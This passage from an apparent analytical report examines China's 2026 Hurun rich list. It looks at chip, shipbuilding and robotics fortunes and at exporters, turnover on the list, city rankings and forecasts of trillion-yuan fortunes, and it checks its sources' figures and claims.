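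Cambricon and MetaX depend most on the controls. Because Nvidia servers are expensive in China, the two companies can sell processors there that would have difficulty competing elsewhere. Hoogewerf puts Cambricon's value at nearly 100 billion dollars, or about 320 times its 2025 profit. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect Chinese companies to keep buying domestic processors in rapidly growing numbers. Even with the controls in place, both companies need Chinese customers to keep investing in AI.

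The controls also hold these companies back. The United States put Cambricon on a trade blacklist in 2022, which limits the company's access to foreign chip factories, and it restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Import replacement gives Chinese designers plenty of customers, but the controls make it harder to produce enough chips for them.

Innolight, by contrast, gains little from Chinese import replacement, because it sells optical modules abroad to the companies building the world's largest data centres. Lifting the chip export controls would not obviously harm it and might help, since Chinese customers with more Nvidia processors would also need more modules. American tariffs or restrictions on Chinese modules would be a bigger threat. Range Intelligent also depends on AI spending, but in China, where its customers need data-centre buildings whichever company's processors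 they use.

Phoenix attributes CXMT's rise to both the recovery in memory prices and the replacement of imports. The company's 2026 profits came mainly from the worldwide rise in DRAM prices. SK hynix, which doesn't rely on Chinese import replacement, had record revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, about four times CXMT's.

Import replacement shows up more clearly in CXMT's valuation. At its August peak, the company was worth two thirds as much as SK hynix had been in mid-July, on about a quarter of the revenue. Investors were paying about 2.7 times as much for each yuan of CXMT's sales as for SK hynix's, perhaps because they expected CXMT to take customers from its foreign competitors for years to come. Import replacement can't explain the whole gap, because the two valuations are six weeks apart and the small number of tradable CXMT shares probably accounts for some of it.

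In June 2026 the US defence department put CXMT's main subsidiary on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military. CXMT told investors that this would not seriously affect its operations, but acknowledged that tighter restrictions could disrupt its supplies.

### The Taiwanese gains

Several of the largest hardware gains belong to people in Taiwan. Wu Xiaobo Channel reports that the Lin family of King Slide had the third-largest increase on the list, 104 billion yuan, which equals 5% of the growth in the list's total wealth. The fortune of Tsai Ming-kai's family rose 151%. His company, MediaTek, designs chips for phones and other devices. The fortune of Morris Chang, the 95-year-old founder of TSMC, rose 64%. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's.

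Phoenix also reports that Jason Chang of ASE, which packages and tests chips, and Bruce Cheng of Delta Electronics, which makes power supplies, are among the hundred richest. All these companies are in the supply chain of American technology groups. The boom that enriched the Lin family included many AI servers that US export controls keep out of mainland China.

These gains are a poor measure of the mainland economy. Some Taiwanese manufacturers, including Delta, have factories and many employees there, but their owners grew richer mostly because of worldwide orders for AI equipment. Using Hurun's semiconductor figures to measure the progress of mainland chipmaking requires first removing the Taiwanese fortunes.

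### Memory prices as a cycle

Memory prices have soared and collapsed before. High prices encourage all producers to build factories, which open years later at about the same time. The extra supply then pushes prices down. Since the factories cost almost as much to run at half capacity as at full capacity, producers keep selling even when they lose money.

CXMT's listing announcement shows the size of these swings. Between 2015 and 2025, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM ranged from 1.78 to 7.89 dollars. In the last slump, it fell by about half between the first half of 2022 and early 2023, and memory makers generally lost money. Zhu's other company, GigaDevice, had milder swings. Its memory chip revenue grew 66% in 2021 and shrank 11.5% in 2022, according to Huxiu.

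Conditions for another slump are building. CXMT told investors that large price rises could not continue and that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were planning substantial new capacity. It also warned that expensive memory could reduce demand for phones and computers, which use most of what it sells. Another 50% fall in prices would have cut its third-quarter revenue by 59 billion yuan, more than the 54 billion yuan of profit attributable to its shareholders. Lower taxes and the outside owners of its factories would absorb part of the loss.

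CXMT, however, has signed long-term supply contracts with several leading customers and expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to stay stable in the fourth quarter. Its latest production process in full use gets at least 50% more chips from each silicon wafer than the previous one, so it should be able to profit at prices that would once have caused a loss. It also took in 255 billion yuan in cash from its operations in the first nine months of 2026, which should help it survive a slump and keep investing. In 2023, by contrast, it was a small producer still filling its first large factories.

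Hoogewerf calls the present boom a memory supercycle, and demand for AI servers could well make it last longer than earlier ones. But one quarter of stable margins is a short time in an industry where factories take years to build. The contracts would protect CXMT in a slump only if they fix prices as well as quantities, and customers may try to renegotiate them when memory gets cheaper. Lower production costs are a stronger reason to think CXMT would come out of the next slump in better shape than it did the last, even if most of this year's profit disappeared.

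Investors seem to expect much of CXMT's profit to disappear. Based on annualised third-quarter profit, its shares traded at about 12 times earnings on 4 December and about 18 times at their August peak. Nongfu Spring, whose profit is growing far more slowly, traded at 21.5 times earnings in September.

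## Manufacturing fortunes from 2022 to 2026

Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei, a married couple who started out weaving cloth, had the second-largest gain in 2026, after Zhang Yiming. Their fortune grew by 112 billion yuan to 302 billion, which put them in the top ten for the first time, in sixth place. They own the Hengli group, which makes fibres and chemicals and has built ships since 2022. Hoogewerf said in 新浪财经 that nobody on the list had surprised him more.

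Whether the couple are an exception to the 2026 fall in older manufacturing fortunes depends on what counts as old. 第一财经's *“江苏首富”，身家一年暴涨1120亿元* (2026) describes them as coming from traditional manufacturing, while Hoogewerf presents their shipbuilding company as a leading example of high-end equipment, a theme that covers 6.4% of entries. Shipbuilding is older than the car industry. If old industries get a modern-sounding label once they do well, the fortunes left under "traditional" will shrink almost by definition.

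### Hengli's shipyard

Chen and Fan bought a nearly bankrupt township textile factory in 1994. During the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when other mills were cutting output, they bought advanced looms cheaply. They then expanded backwards along the supply chain, from cloth into polyester fibre, the chemicals used to make it, and finally crude oil refining on an island near Dalian. 王 (2026), in *多次成功抄底，身家超刘强东2000亿，江苏首富夫妇买对了什么*, reports that Hengli Petrochemical was their main source of wealth until 2025. Its market value passed 320 billion yuan in February 2021, then fell by about two thirds because the industry had too many plants and too little demand.

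The shipyard is about 20 kilometres from the refinery. The South Korean group STX, once the world's fourth-largest shipbuilder, began building it in 2006, during the last shipping boom. Orders collapsed soon after it opened. The yard was losing large sums by 2012 and later went bankrupt, and more than ten attempts to auction its assets failed. Hengli bought them in 2022 for 1.73 billion yuan, according to 第一财经, or 2.11 billion, according to 王. The higher figure may cover more of the yard.

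Shipowners did not trust a builder that had never built a ship, so Hengli placed the first order itself, for two ships. The business then grew very quickly. The figures are in billions of yuan and, from 2025, are for the listed company that now owns the yard.

| Period | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| 2024 | 5.8 | 0.22 |
| 2025 | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

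Hoogewerf credits orders for very large oil tankers. Hengli also builds container ships, bulk carriers and ammonia carriers. It took orders for 207 ships in the first half of 2026, compared with 115 in all of 2025, and had 393 on order at the end of August. Only China State Shipbuilding and South Korea's Hyundai had more. Hengli delivered 11 large ships in August, and at that pace it would take about three years to fill its orders.

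Shipowners are ordering new vessels because many of their ships are old and environmental rules are getting stricter. Hengli's managers add that wars have made customers value secure transport over low prices. Hengli also benefited from being in China, whose yards won 82% of the world's new orders by tonnage in the first nine months of the year.

Full order books don't guarantee a profit, because a shipyard agrees on the price years before it delivers the ship. Suppose it sells a tanker for 120 million dollars and expects to spend 700 million yuan building it. At 7.13 yuan to the dollar, the yard receives 856 million yuan and earns 156 million. At 6.7 yuan, it receives only 804 million and the profit drops by a third, to 104 million. More expensive steel would also reduce the profit. The broker Sinolink Securities, which is optimistic about Hengli, lists exchange rates and material prices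 among the risks.

The yard's history is a good reason for caution, because STX built it near the top of one cycle and Hengli bought it cheaply near the bottom. Analysts at China Securities expect demand for replacement ships to last until about 2030. If Chinese yards expand to meet it, they could have too much capacity when demand fades, as they did after 2008.

### The crockery company behind the fortune

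Hengli put the yard on the stock market through a shell company, a listed company with so little business that its listing is its most valuable asset. The shell, Songfa, made household crockery in the southern city of Chaozhou and had been listed in Shanghai since 2015. Hengli paid 820 million yuan for 29.91% of it in 2018 and then did little with it for six years. By 2024, Songfa's losses and shrinking sales put it at risk of losing its listing. That October, it announced that it would give up ceramics and take over the shipyard company.

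The yard was worth far more than the crockery business, so Songfa issued new shares to pay for it. 金融界's *身家一年大涨1120亿，陈建华、范红卫夫妇靠“抄底”不良资产造富* (2026) puts the price at 8 billion yuan. The couple's stake in Songfa rose from 30.14% to 79.84%.

Songfa's market value grew more than 120-fold in the two years to September 2026, when it briefly passed 220 billion yuan. Its share price rose only about fifteenfold, so the number of shares must have grown about eightfold. Most of the new shares went to Chen and Fan in return for the yard.

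The rise in the yard's value has a firmer basis than most of the big gains in 2026. Its 8 billion yuan valuation was about 36 times its 2024 profit, and its September peak was about 30 times its annualized profit for the first half of 2026. The multiple fell slightly, but profit was running at 32 times its 2024 level. Zhang Yiming's fortune, by contrast, grew in a year when ByteDance's profit fell.

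Thirty times earnings is still a high price for a shipbuilder in a boom, when profits may be close to their peak. Hengli Petrochemical made twice as much profit as Songfa in the first half of 2026, but in November 金融界 valued the couple's stake in Hengli Petrochemical at 86 billion yuan and their stake in Songfa at 121 billion.

Songfa's market value had already fallen by then. If the company was worth 200 billion yuan on 1 September, the couple's shares in it were worth 160 billion, just over half their fortune. By 11 November those shares had lost 39 billion yuan in value. If nothing else had changed, the couple would have 263 billion yuan and rank below Liang Wenfeng.

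Even so, the couple gained far more from their company than Zhu Yiming did from the chipmaker CXMT. Songfa's peak value was about an eighteenth of CXMT's, yet the couple's stake was worth more than Zhu's whole fortune. They could keep 80% of their company because they bought a finished shipyard out of bankruptcy, whereas Zhu needed outside investors to pay for new factories.

### Which manufacturers rose and which fell

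The table compares fortunes from Hengli and other large manufacturers, in billions of yuan. The 2025 figures are worked back from the reported gains, except for Li Shufu's, which is converted from the 31.6 billion dollars in Caproasia's table.

| Owner | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei | Hengli | 190 | 302 | +59% | Ship orders |
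| Zeng Yuqun | CATL | 330 | 385 | +17% | Batteries for cars and power storage |
| He Xiangjian's family | Midea | 278 | 310 | +12% | Sales to businesses |
| Sun Weijie | Jereh | – | – | +141% | Probably energy equipment orders |
| Ren Yuanlin | Yangzijiang | – | – | +68% | Probably ship orders |
| Li Shufu | Geely | 225 | At most 205 | −9% or more | Probably competition among carmakers |

Yangzijiang is a private shipbuilder in Jiangsu province, and its founder's gain suggests that the shipping boom mattered at least as much as anything specific to Hengli. Jereh makes equipment for producing oil and gas. Its founder had the largest percentage gain of the six, which Hoogewerf does not explain. The company has also begun selling gas-turbine generators to American data centres, so some of the increase may come from AI spending.

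He Xiangjian ranks fifth, but his gain is less impressive because the Shenzhen index rose 8% over the same period. 证券时报 credits steady results at Midea, growing sales to other businesses and its listings in both Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Midea is known for air conditioners and washing machines, but it also owns the German robot maker Kuka. Zeng's gain was twice the index's. 证券时报 attributes it to growing demand for electric cars and for large batteries that store electricity for the grid.

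Carmakers that buy CATL's batteries have had a harder time. Li Shufu, the founder of Geely, ranked tenth in 2025 and has since dropped out of the top ten. Chen Tianshi of Cambricon is in the top ten with 205 billion yuan, so Li has at most that much, which is at least 9% less than in 2025. Geely's main car company trades in Hong Kong dollars, so the exchange rate could account for up to about two thirds of that 9%.

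Competition is a likely cause of the rest. Passenger car sales in China rose 6.3% year on year in the first eleven months of 2025, according to 标普信评's *竞争延续，信用分化，2026 年整车制造行业五大趋势* (2025). But car manufacturers' profits grew only 0.6% that year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Profit of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size in 2025*. Price cuts probably offset most of the gain from the extra sales. 标普信评 expected sales in China to be flat in 2026 and fierce competition to keep squeezing margins. A price war hurts battery makers less than carmakers if it increases electric car sales and carmakers can't pass all their price cuts on to suppliers.

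Car parts seem to have done better than cars. 证券时报 cites car parts, consumer electronics components and robots as reasons industrial products have the most entries of any industry.

Profits fell more in Hengli's original industries, by 7.3% in chemicals and 12% in textiles in 2025, according to official figures. But Hengli Petrochemical's profit rose 136% to 7.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while its revenue fell 5%. The company says older plants abroad are closing permanently and small Chinese refineries are leaving the market, which should help the large producers that remain.

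An industry's decline can therefore make its strongest owners richer. The claim that traditional manufacturing fortunes shrank is plausible for the typical owner, since 911 of the 1,434 fortunes on the 2025 list, across all industries, fell or stayed the same over the following year. But six prominent examples aren't enough to confirm or refute a claim about most manufacturers. Testing it would require the median change in fortune for each line of manufacturing, including owners who dropped off the list, with industry labels assigned before anyone knew the results.

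### Robots and the price of Unitree

Hoogewerf says that nearly 80 entries owe their wealth to robots and that robotics entered large-scale commercial use in 2026. The category is broad enough to include drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Its richest member is Frank Wang of the drone maker DJI, with 110 billion yuan, and Qian Dongqi of the vacuum maker Ecovacs is also in it. Both companies were selling to households long before humanoid robots went on sale.

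Including suppliers makes the robotics theme even broader. The Dongshan Precision family's gain probably came from AI servers, so counting them as robot billionaires would greatly overstate the wealth made from robots.

The newcomers' companies are closer to what most people would call robot businesses. The newcomers include Deng Taihua of AgiBot, Guo Yandong of AI² Robotics, 34-year-old Gao Jiyang of Galaxea, and Zhou Yong of Linkerbot, which makes robotic hands. The richest is Wang Xingxing, the 36-year-old founder of Unitree, with 69.5 billion yuan.

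Unitree makes humanoid and four-legged robots. On the day it listed in August 2026, its market value briefly reached 440 billion yuan and Wang's fortune passed 130 billion, which implies that he owns about 30% of the company. Assuming the same stake, his fortune of 69.5 billion yuan on 1 September implies a market value of about 235 billion. In its listing documents, Unitree reported 2025 revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan and profit before one-off items of about 600 million.

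| | Peak on listing day | 1 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang's fortune, billion yuan | 130 | 69.5 |
| Unitree's value, billion yuan | 440 | about 235 |
| Value compared with 2025 revenue | 260 times | 140 times |
| Value compared with 2025 profit | 730 times | 390 times |

Wang lost almost half his fortune within weeks, and the business could not have changed that much in that time. He ranks 78th, but a snapshot at the peak would have placed him above Zhu Yiming, who is 39th with 109 billion yuan. A snapshot in July would have used a pre-listing valuation, which might have been far lower, as CXMT's was.

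The September valuation still requires a large rise in profit. To be worth 235 billion yuan at 25 times earnings, Unitree must make 9.4 billion yuan a year, about 16 times its 2025 profit. Profit would have to double four years in a row just to keep Wang's fortune where it is. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, so it is easy to imagine profit doubling for a year or two. Four years of doubling is harder to imagine because AgiBot and the other newcomers are competing for the same customers, with funding from the same kind of investors.

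### Do exports divide the winners from the losers?

Hoogewerf says selling abroad separates those rising on the list from those falling. A third of the entries are from companies that export, and Phoenix reports that half of those companies earn more than 50% of their revenue abroad.

Selling abroad makes sense for manufacturers, since a carmaker facing a price war at home can look for better margins elsewhere. BYD's sales outside China grew 70% in the first half of 2026 and made up more than half its revenue for the first time. Hengli's three largest shipbuilding customers in 2025 were Greek, German and Norwegian shipping companies, which together provided 54% of sales. Innolight sells most of its optical modules abroad, and its owners gained 82 billion yuan.

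But the winners can't all be exporters. About 510 of the 1,529 entries, or a third, are exporters, while 785 fortunes rose, counting newcomers. Even if every exporter's fortune had risen, at least 275 of the winners, or 35%, would not be exporters. Chen Tianshi of Cambricon and Zhou Chaonan of Range Intelligent, for example, grew richer by serving customers in China.

Some big exporters also did badly. Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, lost more than anyone else on the list. China Daily's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026), citing Hurun's own ranking of brands, reports that Xiaomi earns twice as much abroad as in China. That looks too high, since Xiaomi's 2024 accounts put the foreign share at about 42%, but the company is a large exporter by either figure.

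Of the seven consumer and internet fortunes that shrank most conspicuously, three come from companies that depend heavily on foreign customers: Xiaomi, PDD (which owns Temu) and Pop Mart. Those three fortunes fell by between 36% and 52%, while the four from companies that sell mainly in China fell by between 17% and 47%. Seven fortunes are too few to show that exporting is harmful, but they run counter to Hoogewerf's claim.

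Counting how many of the 510 exporters' fortunes rose would test Hoogewerf's claim better. If exporting made no difference, the count would be about 262, since 51% of all entries rose. If it were 400, then 78% of exporters would have risen, against 38% of everyone else, and he would have a strong case. Hoogewerf doesn't give the count. He names the owners of BYD, DJI, the camera maker Insta360, the fashion retailer Shein and the phone maker Transsion as examples, but doesn't mention whether any of their fortunes grew. Phoenix makes a stronger claim, that most of the fast-rising companies have global revenue, but doesn't give a count either.

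The count should include the 167 dropouts, since exporters who did badly enough to fall off the list would otherwise be left out. It should also compare companies within the same industry, because many exporters make electronics, and AI spending raised the value of electronics companies wherever their customers were. Comparing an air conditioner exporter with an air conditioner maker that sells only in China would be fairer than comparing Innolight with Nongfu Spring.

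A company's foreign share of revenue can also rise because its home sales fall. Suppose a carmaker sells 100 billion yuan of cars abroad and 150 billion at home, so exports bring in 40% of its revenue. If home sales fall to 90 billion, the foreign share rises to 53% even though exports have not grown. Hurun would therefore need to sort companies by how much they sold abroad in 2025 and then see which owners' fortunes grew over the following year.

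## The October 2026 list added up

Most people on the 2025 list did not get richer over the following year. Hurun counts 785 gainers in 2026, but 263 of them are newcomers, so 522 were on the 2025 list. Another 911 people from that list had unchanged wealth, lost money or dropped off. The table compares these figures with those Xu reports for 2025.

| | 2025 list | 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
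| Entries on the previous year's list | 1,094 | 1,434 |
| Of these, grew richer | 822 | 522 |
| Stayed on the list without growing richer | 238 | 744 |
| Dropped out | 38 | 167 |
| Newcomers | 376 | 263 |

The columns don't quite add up. The 2026 figures of 522, 744 and 167 people total 1,433, one fewer than the 2025 list had, and the same sum for 2025 is four too high. Two entries merging into one after a marriage or an inheritance could explain the 2026 gap. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison.

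In 2025, 75% of the people on the previous list grew richer. In 2026 only 36% did, although the list's total wealth rose in both years.

### Dropouts and newcomers

Wu Xiaobo Channel compares the 2026 list to the letter K, with one arm going up and the other down, and points out that 129 more people dropped out than in 2025. Unusually few people dropped out in 2025, only 3% of the previous year's list, compared with 12% in 2026 and 14% to 20% in each year from 2022 to 2024. Hurun (2024) reported 201 dropouts in 2024, 380 over two years and 673 since 2021, which implies 179 in 2023 and 293 in 2022.

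The number of newcomers varies even more. The 2024 list had 54, the fewest in twenty years, which Hoogewerf blamed on a slow economy and a lack of stock market listings. The 2025 list had 376.

A newcomer to the list may already have been rich for years. Someone whose fortune grows from 4.9 to 5.1 billion yuan counts as one. People who return after a few years away must count as newcomers too, because adding 263 newcomers to the 1,434 entries of 2025 and subtracting 167 dropouts gives 1,530. That is one more than the actual total, so there can't be a separate group of returners. Some of the 673 people who dropped out between 2022 and 2024 have probably returned as newcomers.

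新浪财经 reports that 98 of the 138 people on the list aged 40 or under inherited their money rather than founding a company. When a founder's shares pass to several children who each get an entry, the list gets longer without any increase in total wealth.

Hurun's figures for turnover over ten years are hard to compare from one list to the next. In 2024, Hurun said that eight in ten people on the list had not been there ten years earlier. The share was six in ten in 2025, according to Huxiu, and 65% in 2026. The 20-point drop between 2024 and 2025 more likely reflects a change in how Hurun made the comparison than a return of people from earlier lists.

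### The average fortune did not move

The list's total wealth grew 7% and the number of entries 6.6%, so the average fortune hardly changed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total wealth, trillion yuan | 29.9 | 32.0 |
| Entries | 1,434 | 1,529 |
| Average fortune, billion yuan | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The median fortune is about half the average. In 2026, 819 entries have at least 10 billion yuan and 710 have between 5 and 10 billion, so the median is just above 10 billion. The 43 people with at least 100 billion each pull up the average.

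Much of the 2.1 trillion yuan of growth in the total came from changes in who is on the list. Anyone who joins or leaves adds or removes a whole fortune, even if that fortune changed only slightly. Seven newcomers whose fortunes Hurun has announced add 541 billion yuan. They range from Liang Wenfeng, with 280 billion, to Yan Junjie, with 22.5 billion, and the third-richest is Wang Zhiyong of the display maker HKC, with 64.5 billion. The other 256 newcomers have at least 5 billion each, so all 263 add at least 1.8 trillion. The 167 dropouts had at least 835 billion in 2025.

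If the other newcomers have an average of 8 billion yuan each and the dropouts had 6.5 billion, replacing dropouts with newcomers would have added 1.5 trillion yuan to the total. The people on both lists would then have gained only the remaining 0.6 trillion, about 2% of what they had. Both averages are guesses, but plausible ones for people who mostly crossed the cut-off recently, and they suggest that the established rich as a group gained much less than the headline 7%.

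### The ten largest gains

The ten people with the largest gains account for 56% of the 2.1 trillion yuan increase in total wealth, according to 证券时报. That is about 1.18 trillion yuan. The increase is what remains after subtracting losses from gains, so the 56% does not mean that these ten people gained more than the other 775 gainers combined.

A share of a net figure can be almost any size. If one person gains 100 billion yuan, a second gains 20 billion and a third loses 110 billion, the net increase is 10 billion. The first person's gain is 1,000% of the net increase but only 83% of total gains.

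The seven consumer and internet fortunes that fell most conspicuously lost a combined 678 billion yuan in 2026, and people dropping off the list removed at least another 835 billion from its total. For that total to end up 2.1 trillion yuan higher, gains before losses must have been at least 3.6 trillion. The ten largest gains make up at most a third of that. Their true share is lower, because hundreds of other people also lost money, so total gains must have been higher still.

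The 56% also depends on the year. In 2025, when most fortunes grew, the total rose by about 8.8 trillion yuan, and the same ten gains would have made up 13% of that increase.

Newcomers raise the figure further, because Hurun counts their whole fortunes as gains. Liang accounts for 280 billion yuan, or 13% of the net increase, but Hurun had already put his fortune at 33 billion on its global list in early 2025. 证券时报 also reports that the top ten gainers, apparently excluding newcomers, added more than 900 billion yuan. That is about 43% of the net increase.

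The ten largest fortunes add up to 3.44 trillion yuan in 2026, or 10.7% of the list's total, down from about 3.5 trillion, or nearly 12%, in 2025. Wealth became slightly less concentrated even though the gains were concentrated among a few people, because several of the largest losses, including those of Lei Jun and Zhong Shanshan, also occurred near the top.

### Main industries

Hurun publishes each industry's share of entries. Multiplying a share by the length of the list gives the number of people, accurate to about one entry. The 2025 shares come from Huxiu.

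| Main industry | 2025 share | 2025 entries | 2026 share | 2026 entries | Change in entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial products | 16.5% | 237 | 18.5% | 283 | +46 |
| Consumer goods | 10.3% | 148 | 9.7% | 148 | 0 |
| Health | 9.8% | 141 | 8.3% | 127 | −14 |
| Semiconductors | At most 6.4% | At most 92 | 6.9% | 106 | +14 or more |

Property was the fourth-largest industry in 2025 with 6.4%, so semiconductors, which ranked lower, can't have had more than that.

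Industrial products gained 46 entries, almost half of the list's net increase of 95. The sector had about 142 people in 2024, 13% of entries, and that number has doubled in two years. The growth is hard to interpret because the category covers everything from car parts to robots.

Consumer goods make up a smaller share of entries only because the list got longer; the sector had about 148 people in both years. But their share of the list's wealth fell by 1.7 percentage points, according to Wu Xiaobo Channel. If they held 10.3% of the wealth in 2025, the same as their share of entries, their wealth fell 11%, from about 3.1 trillion yuan to 2.75 trillion. The actual 2025 share may be different, but consumer wealth must have shrunk unless that share was above 26%.

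Wu Xiaobo Channel lists food and drink, cars and car parts, and retail separately from consumer goods, and reports that all three lost ground in both entries and wealth. Luan notes that food and drink's share of the list has kept shrinking. Counting these industries as consumer goods might turn the unchanged headcount into a fall.

Health fits Hurun's account of the year less well. Hurun's release lists innovative drugs among the emerging industries producing large numbers of founders, yet health lost about 14 entries, roughly a tenth of its total. Drug companies may have done well while hospitals, vaccine makers or older medical businesses did badly, but the industry shares can't show whether this happened because Hurun puts them all under one heading.

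High-tech fortunes are much more common at the top of the list than further down. According to Hurun figures reported by Liu, 60% of the top 100 and five of the top ten make their money in key sectors such as semiconductors, AI, robotics and new energy. Those four sectors account for at most 29% of entries on the full list, and less once double counting is removed.

Hurun's definition for the top 100 may be wider, however. Four of the top ten clearly belong in these sectors: Zhang Yiming and Liang in AI, Zeng Yuqun in new energy and Chen Tianshi in chips. The fifth could be He Xiangjian, whose appliance company Midea owns a robot maker, or Pony Ma, whose company Tencent also develops AI. If Hurun counted either man, its category would include companies that earn most of their money from other businesses.

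### How much of a record it is

The list has included Hong Kong and Taiwan since 2021, so the six lists from 2021 to 2026 cover the same territory. The table uses the 5 billion yuan cut-off for all six.

| List | Entries | Total wealth, trillion yuan | Dollar billionaires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,465 | about 31 | 1,185 |
| 2022 | 1,305 | about 25 | 946 |
| 2023 | 1,241 | about 23 | 895 |
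| 2024 | 1,094 | 21 | 753 |
| 2025 | 1,434 | 30 | 1,020 |
| 2026 | 1,529 | 32 | 1,176 |

The totals for 2021 and 2022 are estimated from Hong Kong Free Press's figures for 2022, a total of 3.5 trillion dollars and a fall of 18%, so they could be off by a trillion yuan. The billionaire count for 2022 is calculated from Fortune (2023), which reported 895 billionaires, 51 fewer than the year before. The count for 2025 comes from Caproasia.

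The 2026 list is only 4.4% longer than the 2021 list. Its total wealth is a few percent higher, and the average fortune is about the same. Most of the growth since 2024 has been recovery from a long slump.

The Star's *China minted a new billionaire a day last year* (2025) had already called the 1,434 entries of 2025 a record, but the 2021 list had 31 more. Hoogewerf said only that the number had nearly reached its historical peak, according to Xu.

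Inflation makes the fixed cut-off easier to reach, but it explains almost none of the 435 entries the list has gained since 2024. The GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy, had been falling for 12 quarters before it rose in the second quarter of 2026, according to EY's review of the Chinese economy in the first half of that year.

The exchange rate had a larger effect on the number of dollar billionaires, because the billion-dollar threshold fell from 7.1 billion yuan to 6.7 billion. Hurun has 1,529 entries above 5 billion yuan, 1,176 above 6.7 billion and 819 above 10 billion, and interpolating between these counts suggests about 1,120 above 7.1 billion. The weaker dollar therefore accounts for at most 60 of the year's 155 new dollar billionaires. The real effect is smaller, because some fortunes consist of shares that trade in US or Hong Kong dollars, whose dollar value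 doesn't depend on the yuan's exchange rate.

Over five years, the exchange rate has the opposite effect. A dollar cost only about 6.45 yuan in 2021, so it took fewer yuan to be a dollar billionaire than in 2026. At the 2021 rate, the 2026 list would have about 1,220 dollar billionaires, more than the record 1,185 of 2021. The exchange rate could therefore explain the entire shortfall of nine against that record.

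The Associated Press reports that China has 176 more billionaires than the United States, but that comparison mixes two dates. The American figure appears to be the 1,000 that The Standard reported from Hurun's global list, which valued fortunes as of 15 January. China had 1,110 billionaires on that date, a lead of 110. American technology shares have risen a good deal since then, so China's lead in September may not have been 176.

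### Other rankings of 2026

New Fortune magazine, which compiles its ranking separately from Hurun, also found that China's largest fortunes had recovered to about their earlier peak. The 500 entrepreneurs on its list hold shares worth 17 trillion yuan, which 证券时报 describes as a return to the historical high.

Hurun's 500 richest probably have around 23 trillion yuan. This estimate subtracts the other 1,029 fortunes from the list's total of 32 trillion, assuming that the smallest 710 average 7 billion and the next 319 average 12.5 billion. New Fortune's total is about a quarter lower, at least partly because it counts only shareholdings and was published before CXMT and Unitree listed.

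Forbes's estimate of Zhang's wealth is further from Hurun's. Khương (2026), in *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD*, reports that Forbes put it at 69.3 billion dollars on 25 July, five weeks before Hurun's snapshot. Hurun's figure of about 100 billion is more than 40% higher.

Forbes had given the same figure in January, according to The Standard, so it had apparently not revalued ByteDance since. The two rankings already differed by $10 billion then, and Hurun's later increase accounts for the other $20 billion of the gap.

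Forbes' five richest people in China had 251.6 billion dollars in July, while Hurun's top five had about 316 billion in September. Zhang accounts for nearly half of the difference. Bloomberg recalculates its ranking of the world's 500 richest people every trading day, so it doesn't depend on a single date. But daily updates don't help much with valuing ByteDance, which has no daily share price.

### Shenzhen passes Shanghai and Beijing

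Shenzhen has the most entries of any city for the first time. 新浪财经 gives the number who live in each of the leading cities.

| City | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shenzhen | 147 | 177 | +30 |
| Shanghai | 152 | 161 | +9 |
| Beijing | 146 | 140 | −6 |
| Hong Kong | 99 | 102 | +3 |
| Hangzhou | 84 | 88 | +4 |
| Suzhou | 48 | 61 | +13 |
| Guangzhou | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Taipei | 53 | 58 | +5 |

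Beijing led every list from 1999 to 2024. In 2016 it was 127 entries ahead of the second city, but by 2024 its lead had shrunk to three. Hoogewerf correctly predicted then that Shanghai and Shenzhen would both overtake it within a year.

He attributes Shenzhen's gain to its many chip, AI and robot companies and to the recovery of mainland technology shares. Shenzhen has long made electronics, and industrial products, the category that grew most, includes many electronics parts. Suzhou, another manufacturing city, had an even larger percentage gain, at 27%.

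Beijing's loss of six entries is more surprising, since the city is home to ByteDance and several of the best-known AI model companies. These companies have created very large fortunes for a few people. A founder with 670 billion yuan adds one entry to a city's count, as does a parts factory owner with 5 billion. Hurun also assigns people to the city where they live, which may not be where their companies are based. The city figures therefore show where many rich people live, but they are a poor guide to which city's companies gained the most value.

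Hong Kong's number rose from 56 in 2024 to 99 in 2025, then barely changed. The Hang Seng index followed a similar pattern. Part of the jump could also come from better research or from people moving there.

### The trillion-yuan forecast

Hoogewerf expects three people in China to have at least 1 trillion yuan within five years and ten within ten years. China Daily reported that a year earlier the institute had forecast the first such fortune within three to five years, based on the 42% rise in total wealth in 2025. The new forecast is bolder, even though total wealth rose only 7% in 2026.

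The yearly growth that a fortune needs is:

*(1,000 billion ÷ present fortune)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1*

Zhang's fortune needs to grow 8.3% a year to rise from 670 to 1,000 in five years, because 1,000 divided by 670 is 1.49 and the fifth root of that is 1.083. The table gives this rate for him, the two next-richest people and three of the founders Hoogewerf names as candidates for first place.

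| Owner | Fortune in 2026, billion yuan | Yearly growth needed for 1 trillion in five years | In ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang Yiming | 670 | 8% | 4% |
| Zhong Shanshan | 410 | 20% | 9% |
| Zeng Yuqun | 385 | 21% | 10% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 280 | 29% | 14% |
| Chen Tianshi | 205 | 37% | 17% |
| Wang Xingxing | 69.5 | 70% | 31% |

Zhang has a good chance of reaching a trillion yuan. Fortune magazine estimated his wealth at 52.8 billion dollars in 2021, about 340 billion yuan at the time, so it has grown by an average of 14 to 15% a year since then, despite a 28% loss in one year. If he keeps his 20.3% stake, ByteDance's value has to rise from 3.3 trillion yuan to 4.9 trillion for him to reach a trillion.

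The second and third places are much less certain. Zhong's fortune is only about 5% larger than it was five years ago, and it would now need to grow 20% every year. Such forecasts can change quickly. A year earlier, before his 2026 loss, he had 530 billion yuan and would have needed only 13.5%. Zeng's fortune has nearly doubled from about 200 billion yuan in 2024, but that year was a low point for battery makers and so a poor base for projecting growth.

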